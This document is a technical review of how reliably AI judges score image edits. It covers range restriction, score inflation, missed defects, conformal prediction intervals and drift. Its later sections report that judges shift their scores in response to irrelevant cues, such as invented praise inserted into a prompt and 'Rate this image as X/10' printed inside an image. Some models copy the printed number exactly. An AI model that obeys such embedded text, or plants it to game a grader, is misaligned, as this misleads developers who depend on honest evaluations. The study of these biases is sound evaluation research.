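All the edits came from one strong editor, and people rated most of them somewhere between 5 and 6.5. When the things being ranked are nearly alike, the judge's random errors are large compared with the real differences, and any correlation falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relation between the two sets of scores is a straight line and the judge's errors stay the same size, then

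r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

where r is the correlation over a wide range of edits, u is the standard deviation of human ratings in the narrow sample divided by that in the wide one, and r′ is the correlation in the narrow sample. For example, a judge with a correlation of 0.70 on edits of all qualities would drop to 0.31 on a sample with a third of the spread, and to 0.24 on one with a quarter. The judge would be no worse than before. Averages of only five ratings are also noisy, which lowers the correlation further.

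If range restriction were the whole explanation, factors with the same spread of human ratings should have similar correlations. Combining the averages and standard deviations published for each kind of edit gives an approximate spread for each factor:

| Factor | Standard deviation of human ratings | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the instruction | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Unchanged regions | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
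| Identity preservation | 1.02 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Texture and detail | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The explanation fits texture, where people saw little difference between the edits and the judge's scores were unrelated to theirs. It doesn't fit identity preservation, because people saw almost as much variation in it as in alignment, yet a developer can't use the judge's scores to tell which edits kept a face or an object intact. It also doesn't fit the pairs more than two points apart, since those edits are not close in quality.

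Studies with a wider range of edits mostly report better rankings. *ACE-LoRA* (2026), a paper on teaching an image-editing model new tasks one after another, checked its judge on 90 edits chosen to cover different levels of quality. The judge and the experts agreed on which edit was better in 83% of pairs, though agreement on individual tasks ranged from 70% to 95%. The researchers tested rankings as well as scores because they suspected the absolute scores were miscalibrated, particularly for edits that only partly succeed.

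*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* comes closer to testing the single-editor case. Most of its preference pairs imitate reinforcement learning, so both edits come from the same editor. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordered 74% of the pairs correctly. It reached 83% on following the instruction, but 60% on consistency with the source image and 45% on visual quality. Judges can therefore often order one editor's attempts when the difference is clear enough for all five annotators to agree. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, they are better at judging whether the edit was made than what else changed.

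A weak judge can correlate poorly with people even when the edits vary widely in quality. *LMM4Edit* (2025) introduces EBench-18K, which contains 18,360 edits by 17 editors of widely varying ability, each edit rated by 15 people. The scores from InternVL2, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no training on these ratings, had Spearman correlations with the human ratings of 0.63 for visual quality, 0.41 for alignment with the instruction and 0.23 for preservation. The LMM4Edit judge, trained on part of the same dataset, reached 0.88 to 0.91. Both models are older and smaller than GPT-5-mini, so their results cannot show how much of GPT-5-mini's low correlation comes from the narrow range of quality. Running GPT-5-mini on EBench-18K would show this.

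Range restriction probably explains some of the low correlations, but not the judge's failure on identity. It does not explain the inflation, because a narrow sample lowers a correlation without shifting the judge's average away from the human one.

### Deflation, and studies that cannot detect an offset

EBench-18K has far more ratings than the 100-edit study, but it cannot show whether a judge scores too high. The researchers standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. They then averaged these values for each edit to get z, and converted z to a scale of 0 to 100 with the formula 100(z + 3)/6. A generous rater and a strict one who order and space the edits identically therefore contribute the same numbers, and the overall average is about 50 whatever people thought of the edits. This is a sensible way to compare editors,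 but it removes the absolute level of the human ratings, which is needed to measure a judge's offset. *LMM4Edit* therefore reports only correlations.

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* compares the judge's scores with expert ratings of 180 edits. It too reports a Pearson correlation but not the difference between the average judge score and the average expert rating, so the judge's scores could be off by a constant of any size.

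*Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025), one of the few studies to break the comparison down by score, found deflation in the middle of the scale. Six experts rated 100 outputs of two editors on the paper's new benchmark of edits that require reasoning, using the judge's scale of 1 to 5. When the judge gave a 2 or 3, the experts tended to rate the edits higher, both for consistency with the source image and for visual plausibility. The experts agreed closely with the judge on clear failures, and when the judge gave a 5, their average was between 4.7 and 4.8 on each of the three criteria.

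Part of that pattern could arise even if the judge isn't harsh. The judge gave a 5 to a large share of the outputs, so a typical edit was good. If its errors are random, some of the edits it scores 2 or 3 are good ones that it underrated by accident, and experts will rate that group higher on average. When the judge gives the maximum score, experts can only match it or go lower. Grouping edits by the judge's score therefore tends to show deflation at the bottom and inflation at the top, even for a judge whose overall average is right. Comparing the judge's overall average with the experts' would be a better test of whether it scores too low or too high.

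Deflation was greater in the data of Liu and colleagues. With a prompt that describes the scale for each factor, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores than people did on 11 of the 12 factors, and it averaged 4.49 against their 5.47 when each kind of edit had equal weight. It also used the scale in almost the opposite way to GPT-5-mini. Its scores for unchanged regions in the six relation edits averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 3, which is possible only if three edits got a 1 and three got a 7. People's ratings of the same edits averaged 4.99 with a standard deviation of 0.43.

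However, the table containing this result lists an average of 5.41 for GPT-5-mini with this prompt, while another table lists 6.43 for the same model and prompt. At least one of the tables must come from a different run or setting. If it is the first, the Gemini figures may not be comparable with the human ratings at all. Whether a judge scores above or below human raters probably does depend on the model, but this result is weak evidence for that.

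### Missed defects as a cause of inflation

A judge that overlooks a flaw has no reason to deduct points for it. Suppose people start from a maximum score M and take off D points for the defects in an edit. If the judge notices a share p of those defects, weighted by how serious they are, and otherwise agrees with people, then

judge = M − p·D = (1 − p)·M + p·human

This is a straight line with slope p, so missed defects both inflate and compress the scores. On a 7-point scale with p = 0.5, an edit people rate 6 gets 6.5, and one they rate 4 gets 5.5. The worst edits gain the most, as counting edits do in the table above.

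In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted known defects to measure how often judges miss them. Their image results concern pictures generated from a text prompt, so the judge sees no source image. For each of 750 prompts, they generated a good image with Gemini 3 Pro Image, then had the same model edit one error into it. The errors include a blue car where the prompt asks for a red one, a shadow that points toward the light, and a misspelled shop sign. Human reviewers kept the errors that were subtle but serious enough to deserve a lower score. Four judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) then scored the good and flawed images separately.

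The score did not change in 32% to 56% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch, and clashes of style within a scene were the easiest. More reasoning did not reliably help. On one prompt, the judges missed more errors in images at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium one.

The true rate of missed errors may be even higher, because some of the apparent detections are probably variation between two scorings of similar images. Khan and colleagues also tested harmless changes, which should not change the score. With the simplest prompt, scores stayed the same after 55% to 68% of the harmless changes and after 46% to 55% of the planted errors. Each judge's score changed only about 9 to 14 percentage points more often after a planted error than after a harmless change.

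Judges sometimes mention an error in their written justification without lowering the score. The researchers found such cases by having another model read the Gemini judge's justifications. Counting these errors as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors were missing from the justifications too. For the most part, the judge seems either not to have detected them or not to have classified them as errors.

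Editing can also make unwanted changes to the source image, a defect this experiment does not cover. Ku and colleagues had already found that judges often missed small local changes between two images. The identity preservation scores, which were highly inflated and uncorrelated with people's ratings, look like the same failure. If the judge rarely detects that a face has changed, it will give nearly every edit a high identity score, and the few lower scores will have little to do with what people see.

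A single detection rate does not fit the data of Liu and colleagues, however. For instruction fidelity, people deducted an average of 1.03 points from the maximum for removals, and the judge deducted 0.57. For action edits, which change what a person or animal is doing, people deducted 1.31 points and the judge only 0.12. If undetected flaws account for the difference, the judge detected a bit more than half of what people penalized in removals and less than a tenth of what they penalized in action edits. That is plausible, because an object that should have disappeared is easier to spot than a slightly wrong pose, and it would explain why the inflation varies so much by kind of edit.

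The inflation probably has causes other than missed defects. Many people avoid the top of a rating scale, so annotators might give a flawless edit a 6 where the judge gives it a 7, and the judge's score would look inflated even though it had missed nothing. GPT-5-mini may also give higher scores to edits from an editor made by the same company, which a study with a single editor cannot test. Planting known defects in edits and having both people and the judge rate the two versions would separate these causes. When a defect is added, the judge's score would fall as much as people's if it only uses the scale more generously, but less if it misses the defect.

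## Prediction intervals and the gap between ranking and scoring

A judge's average inflation is little help in estimating the error in its score for a single edit, which may be two points too high or one point too low. To estimate how far off each score might be, Kumar and colleagues built a prediction interval around it, a range meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. Many of the intervals were so wide that the researchers concluded the judges can rank but cannot score. The judges in their study graded written answers to questions about images, not image edits.

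### How conformal prediction builds an interval

The method, conformal prediction, needs a set of answers that people have already rated. Kumar and colleagues took their version from *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to judges of text. The simplest form has five steps.

1. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 5. At the point where it writes the score, it assigns a probability to each score it could write. The researchers record the logarithms of these five probabilities as x.
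2. They fit a predictor f that estimates the human rating y from x.
3. They measure the error |y − f(x)| on n rated answers and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the error at position 0.9(n + 1) in that list, rounded up, and call it q.
5. For a new answer, the interval runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 19 rated answers, q is the 18th smallest error. If q is 1.3 and the predictor scores a new answer 3.6, the interval runs from 2.3 to 4.9. The new answer's error is still unknown, but if it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 errors, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than q, which gives the 90%.

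This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the rated answers and the new one together does not change their joint probability distribution. The 90% coverage then holds for any distribution of the data and any measure of error, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains, but a poor predictor produces wide intervals. A random split of one dataset meets the assumption, but new data of a different kind generally does not. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on ratings of news summaries and tested on summaries of dialogues, coverage for one judge and criterion fell to 18%.

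The errors in step 3 should also come from answers that were not used to fit f, because a predictor is usually more accurate on the data it was fitted to. Kumar and colleagues describe using the same half of their data for both steps. With about 2,900 answers in that half, this did no visible harm, as the intervals for one judge, LLaVA-Critic, covered 90.0% of the ratings in the other half.

In the simplest form, every interval has the same width. Kumar and colleagues mostly used a variant called R2CCP, which Guha, Natarajan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*. A small neural network takes the five log-probabilities and assigns a probability to each of 41 closely spaced ratings. The error becomes −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the human rating. The interval for a new answer covers the ratings with high enough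 probability, so it is narrower when the network concentrates its probability on fewer ratings.

### Fourteen tasks and three judges

The human ratings come from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, a benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024). Six of its authors annotated it independently. Kumar and colleagues used 5,717 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 by one person. The answers come from 14 visual tasks, such as describing photographs, reading charts and solving maths problems with diagrams.

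The three judges were LLaVA-Critic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge; Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter general reasoning model; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They matched the human rating exactly on 32% to 34% of the answers and missed it by two points or more on 24% to 30%. Stronger judges were available by 2026, so the exact interval widths may be out of date.

The researchers repeated the random split into halves ten times and averaged the results. This table gives the mean interval widths for LLaVA-Critic, including on Polaris, a separate set of image captions with several annotators per caption.

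| Data | Mean width | Divided by 4 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (image aesthetics) | 2.08 | 52% | 42% |
| All 14 tasks together | 3.05 | 76% | 61% |
| InfographicsVQA | 3.50 | 88% | 70% |
| Polaris captions | 0.68 | 17% | 14% |

The paper's abstract and its comparison with Polaris divide the interval width by 5, the number of possible scores, while its discussion of individual tasks divides by 4, the distance from 1 to 5. Dividing by 4 is correct, since an interval that covers the whole scale is 4 points wide.

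The widths for individual tasks are also less reliable than the overall one. Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate network for each task, often on about 200 answers, and they report no coverage rates for these fits. Sheng and colleagues, with about 100 answers for calibration, found that R2CCP covered only about 84% to 88% of the ratings. Coverage may have been similarly low here. On MM-Vet, the smallest task with 258 answers, R2CCP reduced the width from the simple method's 3.39 to 2.18, by far the largest reduction. Some of that narrowing could be due to overfitting.

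### Intervals without a judge

A width of 3.05 means little without knowing how wide the intervals would be without the judge. Kumar and colleagues publish the counts needed to work this out. People gave 641 answers a 1, 707 a 2, 1,263 a 3, 1,791 a 4 and 1,314 a 5. The first column of the next table describes an imaginary judge that gives every answer a 4 and always reports the interval from 2 to 5.

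| | Always 4 | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 31.3% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Within one point | 76.4% | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.035 | 1.031 | 1.005 | 1.122 |
| Mean interval width | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.85 |
| Coverage | 88.8% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% |

By these measures, the three real judges are barely better than a baseline that doesn't use the answer, and sometimes worse. If the constant interval were extended to the whole scale for a random one in nine answers, its coverage would rise to 90% and its mean width would be 3.11. The intervals from LLaVA-Critic's scores are therefore about 0.06 points narrower than this on average, and those from Gemini's about a quarter of a point narrower. Most of the width reflects how much the human ratings vary.

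Kumar and colleagues stress that the tasks come in nearly the same order of interval width whichever judge they use, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 and 0.82 between LLaVA-Critic and Gemini. They conclude that the difficulty of the task determines the width. The human ratings could also explain the order, because all three judges are compared with the same ones. If people's ratings vary more on one task than on another, weak judges will all have wider intervals on that task.

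The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because people rate in whole numbers. An interval from 1.4 to 4.6 contains the same possible ratings as one from 2 to 4, so trimming it would make it 1.2 points narrower without losing coverage. Kumar and colleagues give a formula for such a trim, but their adjusted intervals are wider than the originals (average width 3.60, with 98.1% coverage), so the adjustment must mostly have moved the ends outward. Sixty-nine percent of the adjusted intervals span the whole scale from 1 to 5, so they rule out no rating.

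The 90% is also an average over all the answers. The constant interval from 2 to 5 contains every rating except the 1s. LLaVA-Critic's unadjusted intervals have a milder form of the same problem. They contain the human rating for more than 98% of the answers that people rated 3 or 4, but for only 53% of those that people rated 1. A developer who uses the intervals to catch terrible outputs would get much less than 90% reliability on those outputs.

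### Why inflation does not widen the intervals

The predictor learns how the judge's output relates to human ratings. If a judge gives a 5 to everything people rate 4, and a 4 to everything they rate 3, the predictor learns to subtract one and the intervals can be very narrow. They can also be narrow when the judge compresses its scores, as long as it still gives different outputs to answers of different quality. The width therefore measures scatter and disagreement among people, not the offset.

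Sheng and colleagues give an example from text evaluation. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and its scores were off by almost two points on average. Yet the R2CCP intervals built from the same judge's output were only 0.92 points wide, and their midpoints were off by about half a point.

Across the 14 visual tasks, too, LLaVA-Critic's average signed error is nearly unrelated to the interval width (Spearman correlation 0.13). It scored AesBench answers 0.49 points too high on average and InfographicsVQA answers only 0.18 too high, but AesBench has the narrowest intervals and InfographicsVQA the widest. Kumar and colleagues note that a biased but consistent judge gets narrower intervals, although their title suggests that wide intervals are a sign of bad scores in general.

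LLaVA-Critic's overall offset on these tasks, +0.38, accounts for only about 7% of its mean squared error, so subtracting it from every score would hardly help. In the fluency example, by contrast, most of the error is systematic and a correction can remove it.

### The ranking-scoring gap

To find tasks on which a judge ranks well but scores badly, Kumar and colleagues define a ranking-scoring gap:

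gap = |r| − (1 − w/4)

where r is the Pearson correlation between judge and human scores on a task and w is the mean interval width. The part in brackets is 1 for an interval of zero width and 0 for one that covers the whole scale. They read a positive gap as strong ranking with unreliable scores, and a negative gap as the reverse.

Of the 14 tasks, LLaVA-Critic has its highest correlation, 0.507, on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. The width there is 3.08, so the gap is 0.507 − (1 − 0.77) = +0.28. ChartQA's gap is also positive for the other two judges, at +0.14 for Phi-4 and +0.20 for Gemini. On WIT, which draws on images and text from Wikipedia, LLaVA-Critic has a correlation of 0.164 and a width of 2.38, so its gap is 0.164 − (1 − 0.595) = −0.24. The paper lists LLaVA-Critic's gap on MM-Vet as +0.195, but the formula gives −0.195.

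Kumar and colleagues take ChartQA as a case where the judge orders answers correctly but can't place them on the scale. A correlation of 0.507 is modest, however. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to 67% for ChartQA. Guessing would get 50%.

Such a correlation is too low to produce narrow intervals. With a straight-line relation and normally distributed errors, the width of a 90% interval is about

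w = 3.29 · s · √(1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation of the human ratings. Without the judge, r is 0 and the width is 3.29s. A correlation of 0.164 makes the interval 1% narrower than that, and 0.507 makes it 14% narrower. Halving the width takes a correlation of 0.87. A judge can thus have the best correlation in the study and still leave most of the uncertainty in place, with no special weakness in absolute scoring.

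The formula only approximates a five-point scale, but it also shows how ChartQA could have wider intervals than WIT despite its better correlation. People's ratings would only need to vary about one and a half times as much on ChartQA as on WIT. That is plausible, because an answer about a chart is often plainly right or wrong.

The gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. If people give almost every answer in a task a 4 or a 5, an interval one point wide might cover 90% of the ratings even for a judge with a correlation of 0. The gap would then be 0 − (1 − 0.25) = −0.75. By the definition above, this judge is an excellent scorer and a poor ranker, but its interval is narrow only because the human ratings vary so little.

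The raw scores are better evidence for the headline claim. Gemini is the best ranker of the three judges, with the highest correlation over all the tasks (0.459), but it is also the least accurate scorer, with the largest mean absolute error (1.122). Phi-4 has the lowest correlation (0.303) and the smallest error (1.005). Gemini gives many 1s and 5s, which makes it less accurate on answers that people rate in the middle. It still has the narrowest intervals, because the predictor can correct its extreme use of the scale, so the intervals do not reveal the problem.

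### Errors at each human rating

Kumar and colleagues also grouped the answers by human rating and, within each group, averaged the judge's score minus that rating. The last column of this table was added for this report and is explained below.

| Human rating | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini | A perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 | +0.73 |
| 2 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
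| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 | −0.47 |

Kumar and colleagues interpret this as compression toward the middle of the scale in all three judges. However, part of the pattern would appear even if the judges did not compress their scores.

Each answer has one rating from one person, who may have been in a strict mood or missed something. Some mediocre answers therefore got 1s, and some merely good ones got 5s. A judge that gave every answer the average rating of a large crowd would then seem to score the 1s too high and the 5s too low, an effect called regression to the mean.

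To put a number on it, suppose that a share λ of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences in quality and the rest from noise. For a perfect judge, the average error at human rating h is then about

(1 − λ)(m − h)

where m is the average human rating, 3.43 in these data. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.7. In this model λ is also the correlation between two people's ratings, for which Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024), in *Polos*, cite a figure of about 0.73 for one set of image captions. The human raters of edits in the VIEScore study correlated at only 0.42. With that value, a perfect judge would appear to overrate the worst items by 1.4 points and underrate the best by 0.9.

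Gemini is the clearest case because it shows the pattern even though its scores are more spread out than the human ratings. The paper's table of judge scores against human ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.62 for Gemini's scores, compared with 1.27 for the human ratings. LLaVA-Critic's scores have a standard deviation of 1.20, so they are only slightly compressed.

Grouping the same data by the judge's score reverses the pattern. Answers that LLaVA-Critic scores 1 have an average human rating of 2.1, and those it scores 5 average 3.9.

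Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain all of the judge's error. Even after subtracting LLaVA-Critic's overall offset of +0.38, it rates the worst answers higher than the perfect judge in the table would. Missing errors in those answers would have that effect. A second independent rating of each answer would show how much of the difference is due to the judge. Researchers could group the answers by one person's rating and measure the judge's average error against the other person's. A perfect judge would then have an average error of zero in every group.

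### One annotator or several

Noise in the human ratings also widens the intervals, because each interval has to contain a single person's rating. If single ratings scatter around the crowd's average with a standard deviation of 0.7, a judge that predicted the average exactly would still need intervals 2.3 points wide to contain 90% of the ratings. If the target were the average of eight ratings, intervals 0.8 points wide would be enough.

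Human raters face the same limit. Sheng and colleagues picked one of three annotators at random and used that person's rating to predict the average of all three. The prediction intervals were between 0.67 and 2.67 points wide, depending on the dataset and the criterion, even though the average included that rating.

Intervals fitted to single ratings are usually wider than they need to be to cover the average human rating. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, using pictures that about 50 people had sorted into categories. When they calibrated on one person's labels with a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority's choice about 93% of the time. But the effect depends on the kind of noise. In one of their simulations, mistakes always turned the rarest category into the most common one, and coverage fell. *Adaptive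 conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also shows that noise can raise or lower coverage. Coverage could similarly fall for judges if annotators share a reluctance to give low ratings.

Kumar and colleagues use Polaris, a dataset of rated captions, as evidence on label quality. Wada and colleagues built it from 131,020 ratings by 550 people, about eight per caption. On 8,726 of these captions, LLaVA-Critic's scores had a correlation of 0.906 with the average human rating, and its prediction intervals were 0.68 points wide, 4.5 times narrower than on the 14 tasks. It also no longer scored bad work too high. Captions in the lowest group got an average score of 1.01, compared with 2.73 for the worst answers in the other benchmark.

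Kumar and colleagues credit the cleaner ratings and the simpler task, but the comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The captions also seem to include many easy cases. LLaVA-Critic matched the human rating on 99.6% of the captions in the lowest group and on no more than 64% in any other group. Its overall match rate of 80.9% requires at least 47% of the captions to be in the lowest group. A judge can therefore achieve a low average interval width by recognising obviously bad captions.

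The choice of judge also affects the width of the intervals. Phi-4, with its reasoning switched off, graded the same 8,726 captions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.036 with the human ratings, and its intervals were 2.96 points wide. With reasoning, on 924 captions, they were 3.60 points wide. Good ratings and a simple task are therefore not enough to produce narrow intervals. The paper's claim that widths depend primarily on the task and the ratings, not on the model, does not fit its own results on Polaris. Its title does not fit them either, because LLaVA-Critic could both rank and score these captions.

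### What would carry over to image edits

Applying these findings to edits is an inference. In the 14 tasks, the judge checks a text against one image, but a judge of edits must compare two images and notice what changed. In the closest published test, reported in an appendix, Sheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL rate how well images generated from text prompts matched those prompts. Each image also had three human ratings. The intervals were 2.43 points wide on a five-point scale and covered 88.4% of the average human ratings.

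The width formula gives a rough estimate for edits. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between GPT-5-mini's scores and people's, which would make the intervals about 3% narrower than they would be without the judge. The correlation of 0.38 that Ku and colleagues reported for GPT-4o would make them 7.5% narrower. These are correlations with the judge's final scores, and a predictor that also uses the probabilities behind those scores might do somewhat better.

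A single calibration for all kinds of edit would probably be a mistake, since inflation varies so much between removals and counting edits. Mondrian conformal prediction instead computes a separate threshold for each group. Kumar and colleagues tried it with easy, medium and hard tasks. The adjusted intervals for the easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, and coverage on the hard ones rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. Pooling judges was less useful, as a predictor given the log-probabilities of all three produced wider intervals (3.14) than one given only Gemini's (2.85), perhaps because there were too few rated answers to train a predictor with 15 inputs. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) continues the work on combining judges, using text.

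The main burden is collecting human ratings. With about 1,700 rated answers for calibration, coverage on the 14 tasks was 88.7%, slightly under the target. A separate threshold for each kind of edit would need enough ratings of each kind, and EBench-18K could supply many of them. Its ratings are standardised, so they can't be used to detect inflation in a judge's scores, but that does not matter here because the predictor corrects for any constant offset.

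## Drift when the presentation or the judge changes

A correction learned from human-rated edits works only while the judge keeps scoring in the same way. Drift is a change in the judge's score for an edit whose quality has not changed. A reworded prompt, a watermark on the image or a new version of the model may cause it. If a developer subtracts one point from every score to cancel a fixed offset, and an upgrade then makes the judge one point stricter, the corrected scores will be one point too low.

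### Telling drift from noise

The basic test for drift is paired scoring, in which the judge scores the same edits under the old and new conditions. Subtracting each edit's old score from its new one cancels out differences in quality between edits. The average change shows the direction of any drift, and the average absolute change shows how far individual scores moved.

The average size of a score change is rarely zero, because most judges give somewhat different scores when asked the same question twice. If each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two scores for the same edit differ by about 1.13σ on average. Researchers therefore need a noise floor, which is the average change to expect when nothing relevant has changed. They can measure it by repeating identical queries or by using a sham change, which processes the image in the same kind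 of way as a real change but leaves it looking the same.

Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next token, does not remove the noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two text models' answers to 500 prompts, then reran the same setup on the same version of the model at temperature 0. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. In another setup, Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. This lowered the overall score by 4.09 points, and the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher than in the reruns. Without the reruns, all of the changed outcomes would have looked like an effect of the instructions.

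Noise also determines how many edits a test needs. If a judge's scores move by an average of 1.5 points in either direction between two runs, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The average signed shift has a standard error of 0.42 points with 20 edits and 0.08 points with 600. A real shift of half a point would be hard to see with 20 edits but obvious with 600.

### Thirteen cues that should not matter

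Huang and colleagues ran such a test on judges of image edits. Their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, contains 1,196 real edits from five published collections and 13 cues that should leave a judge's verdict unchanged. One cue swaps the order of two edits in a pairwise comparison, which reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts. The other 12 also apply to pointwise scoring:

- Two add a sentence to the prompt. One claims that previous reviewers rated the edit very highly, and the other names the model that made it.
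- Six alter the edited image without regard to where the edit is. They raise the saturation or brightness by 20%, apply a warm filter, or add a black border, a watermark or a band containing a word from the instruction.
- Four take account of the edited region. They draw a red box around it, show it magnified in a corner, print the instruction as a caption, or place an unrelated sticker elsewhere in the picture.

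Each judge gave three ratings from 1 to 10, for instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation. As a sham change, the researchers saved the image again as a high-quality JPEG. They also repeated 200 queries with nothing changed at all. The published table multiplies the average changes by ten. Here they are in points, as the range across the three ratings:

| Judge | JPEG saved again | Same query again | Invented praise | Sticker |
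|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.82–1.15 | 1.08–1.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.52–1.75 | 1.30–1.51 | 1.81–1.85 | 1.48–1.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27–0.31 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.89–1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.24–0.37 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.35–0.60 | 1.13–1.64 |
| GPT-4o with VIEScore rules | 0.37–0.49 | 0.29–0.38 | 0.50–0.73 | 0.81–1.08 |

A one-point change would mean a lot for Kimi but little for Gemini, whose ratings moved by more than one point when the researchers only re-saved the image.

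The invented praise raised all three ratings from all five judges, by between 0.21 and 0.69 points on average. This is the cleanest evidence of drift in the study because the praise didn't change the images. Naming the editing model raised some ratings and lowered others. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), however, reports higher scores for identical medical images when they were attributed to prestigious institutions.

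A sticker covering at most 4% of the frame moved every judge's ratings further than any change to the whole image did. On average, it lowered all three ratings. Ratings for instruction adherence fell by 0.63 to 1.04 points, although the sticker was outside the edited region.

Higher saturation, extra brightness, the watermark, the border and the text band each moved Gemini's instruction-adherence rating by only about 0.8 points, less than half as much as saving the image again. This is odd, because a visible change should not produce less noise than an invisible one. The researchers may have collected some of the scores at different times, and the service may have behaved differently in between. They could not rule this out because they reached the judges through a relay that did not reveal which model version had answered.

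If Gemini's noise floor is too high for some of the cues, comparing scores against it can hide real drift. The text band moved Gemini's editing-quality rating by 0.95 points on average, well below the floor of 1.52. But the signed average was −0.77, so about nine-tenths of the total movement was downward, whereas random noise would push scores up about as often as down.

### Whether the cues really left quality intact

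A lower score is evidence of drift only if the edit has not become worse. Huang and colleagues used three vision-language models and people to check whether the edits had become worse, and they also tested these models on deliberately damaged edits. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged more edits as the researchers reverted the edited region further toward the source image. GPT-4o-mini usually detected blur but rarely detected that an edit had been undone, so its approval adds little evidence that an edit still follows the instruction.

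People looked at 30 examples of each image cue and said whether it had changed how well the editor carried out the task. Only the magnified inset raised doubts, and the researchers left it out of their totals. People said it had changed the edit at least slightly in 11 of 30 cases, compared with none of the 30 sham images.

These checks are weaker for two of the three ratings. People were told to ignore the added box, caption or sticker and consider only the requested edit, but the judges also had to rate detail preservation. A sticker that is not in the source image is an unrequested change, so a careful person might deduct points for it too. GPT-5.5 lowered its detail-preservation rating by 1.71 points, and some of that may be deserved. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing bias from a fair penalty would require human ratings of both versions. Without those ratings, the sticker's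 effect on instruction adherence is better evidence of drift than its larger effect on preservation.

### Effects on rankings

Huang and colleagues compared the Spearman correlation between judge and human ratings with and without each cue. Excluding the inset, 34 of the 165 comparisons showed a significant change, and 33 of those changes were decreases. Shifting every edit's score by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, so the cues must have shifted some edits more than others, at least in those cases.

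The decreases were most common for cues that depend on the edited region. The red box had the most consistent effect, although it points to the edit and might have been expected to help. It lowered the correlation by 0.086 on average across the five judges and the two collections with suitable human ratings. The largest drop was 0.213, for GPT-4o with the VIEScore rules.

Drift does more harm when it affects only one editor, as it could if a company's editor stamped its outputs with a logo. The researchers simulated this by adding a cue to only one editor's images. On EBench-18K, with 17 editors, the text band lowered an editor's rank by 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, depending on the judge, and under every judge it could change which editor came first. On ImagenHub, with eight editors, the same band lowered an editor's rank by less than one place and never changed which editor came first.

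Taking the median of the five judges' standardised scores did not solve the problem. The median still rose with the invented praise and fell with the sticker, because each cue shifted all five judges' scores in the same direction. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, also showed the six cue effects that the first five shared.

### Numbers inside the picture

A number written in an image can shift a model's score toward that number. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to the anchors that define a rating scale. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested it on six small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) with 700 street photographs, not edits. Each photograph had the words "Rate this image as X/10" printed on it, where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The models were told to score visual appeal from 0 to 10.

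The average size of the shift ranged from 0.63 points for Gemma-4-E4B to 2.42 for Qwen3-VL-8B. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B returned exactly the printed number for every photograph marked 2, 4, 6 or 8. A printed 0 lowered this model's scores by 3.99 points and an 8 raised them by 3.37, so the fact that the label hides part of the picture cannot explain the result.

"Score: X/10" was usually even more effective than this wording, which suggests that the models were not just obeying a phrase that resembles an instruction. "Another person rated this X/10" was usually the least effective. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem.

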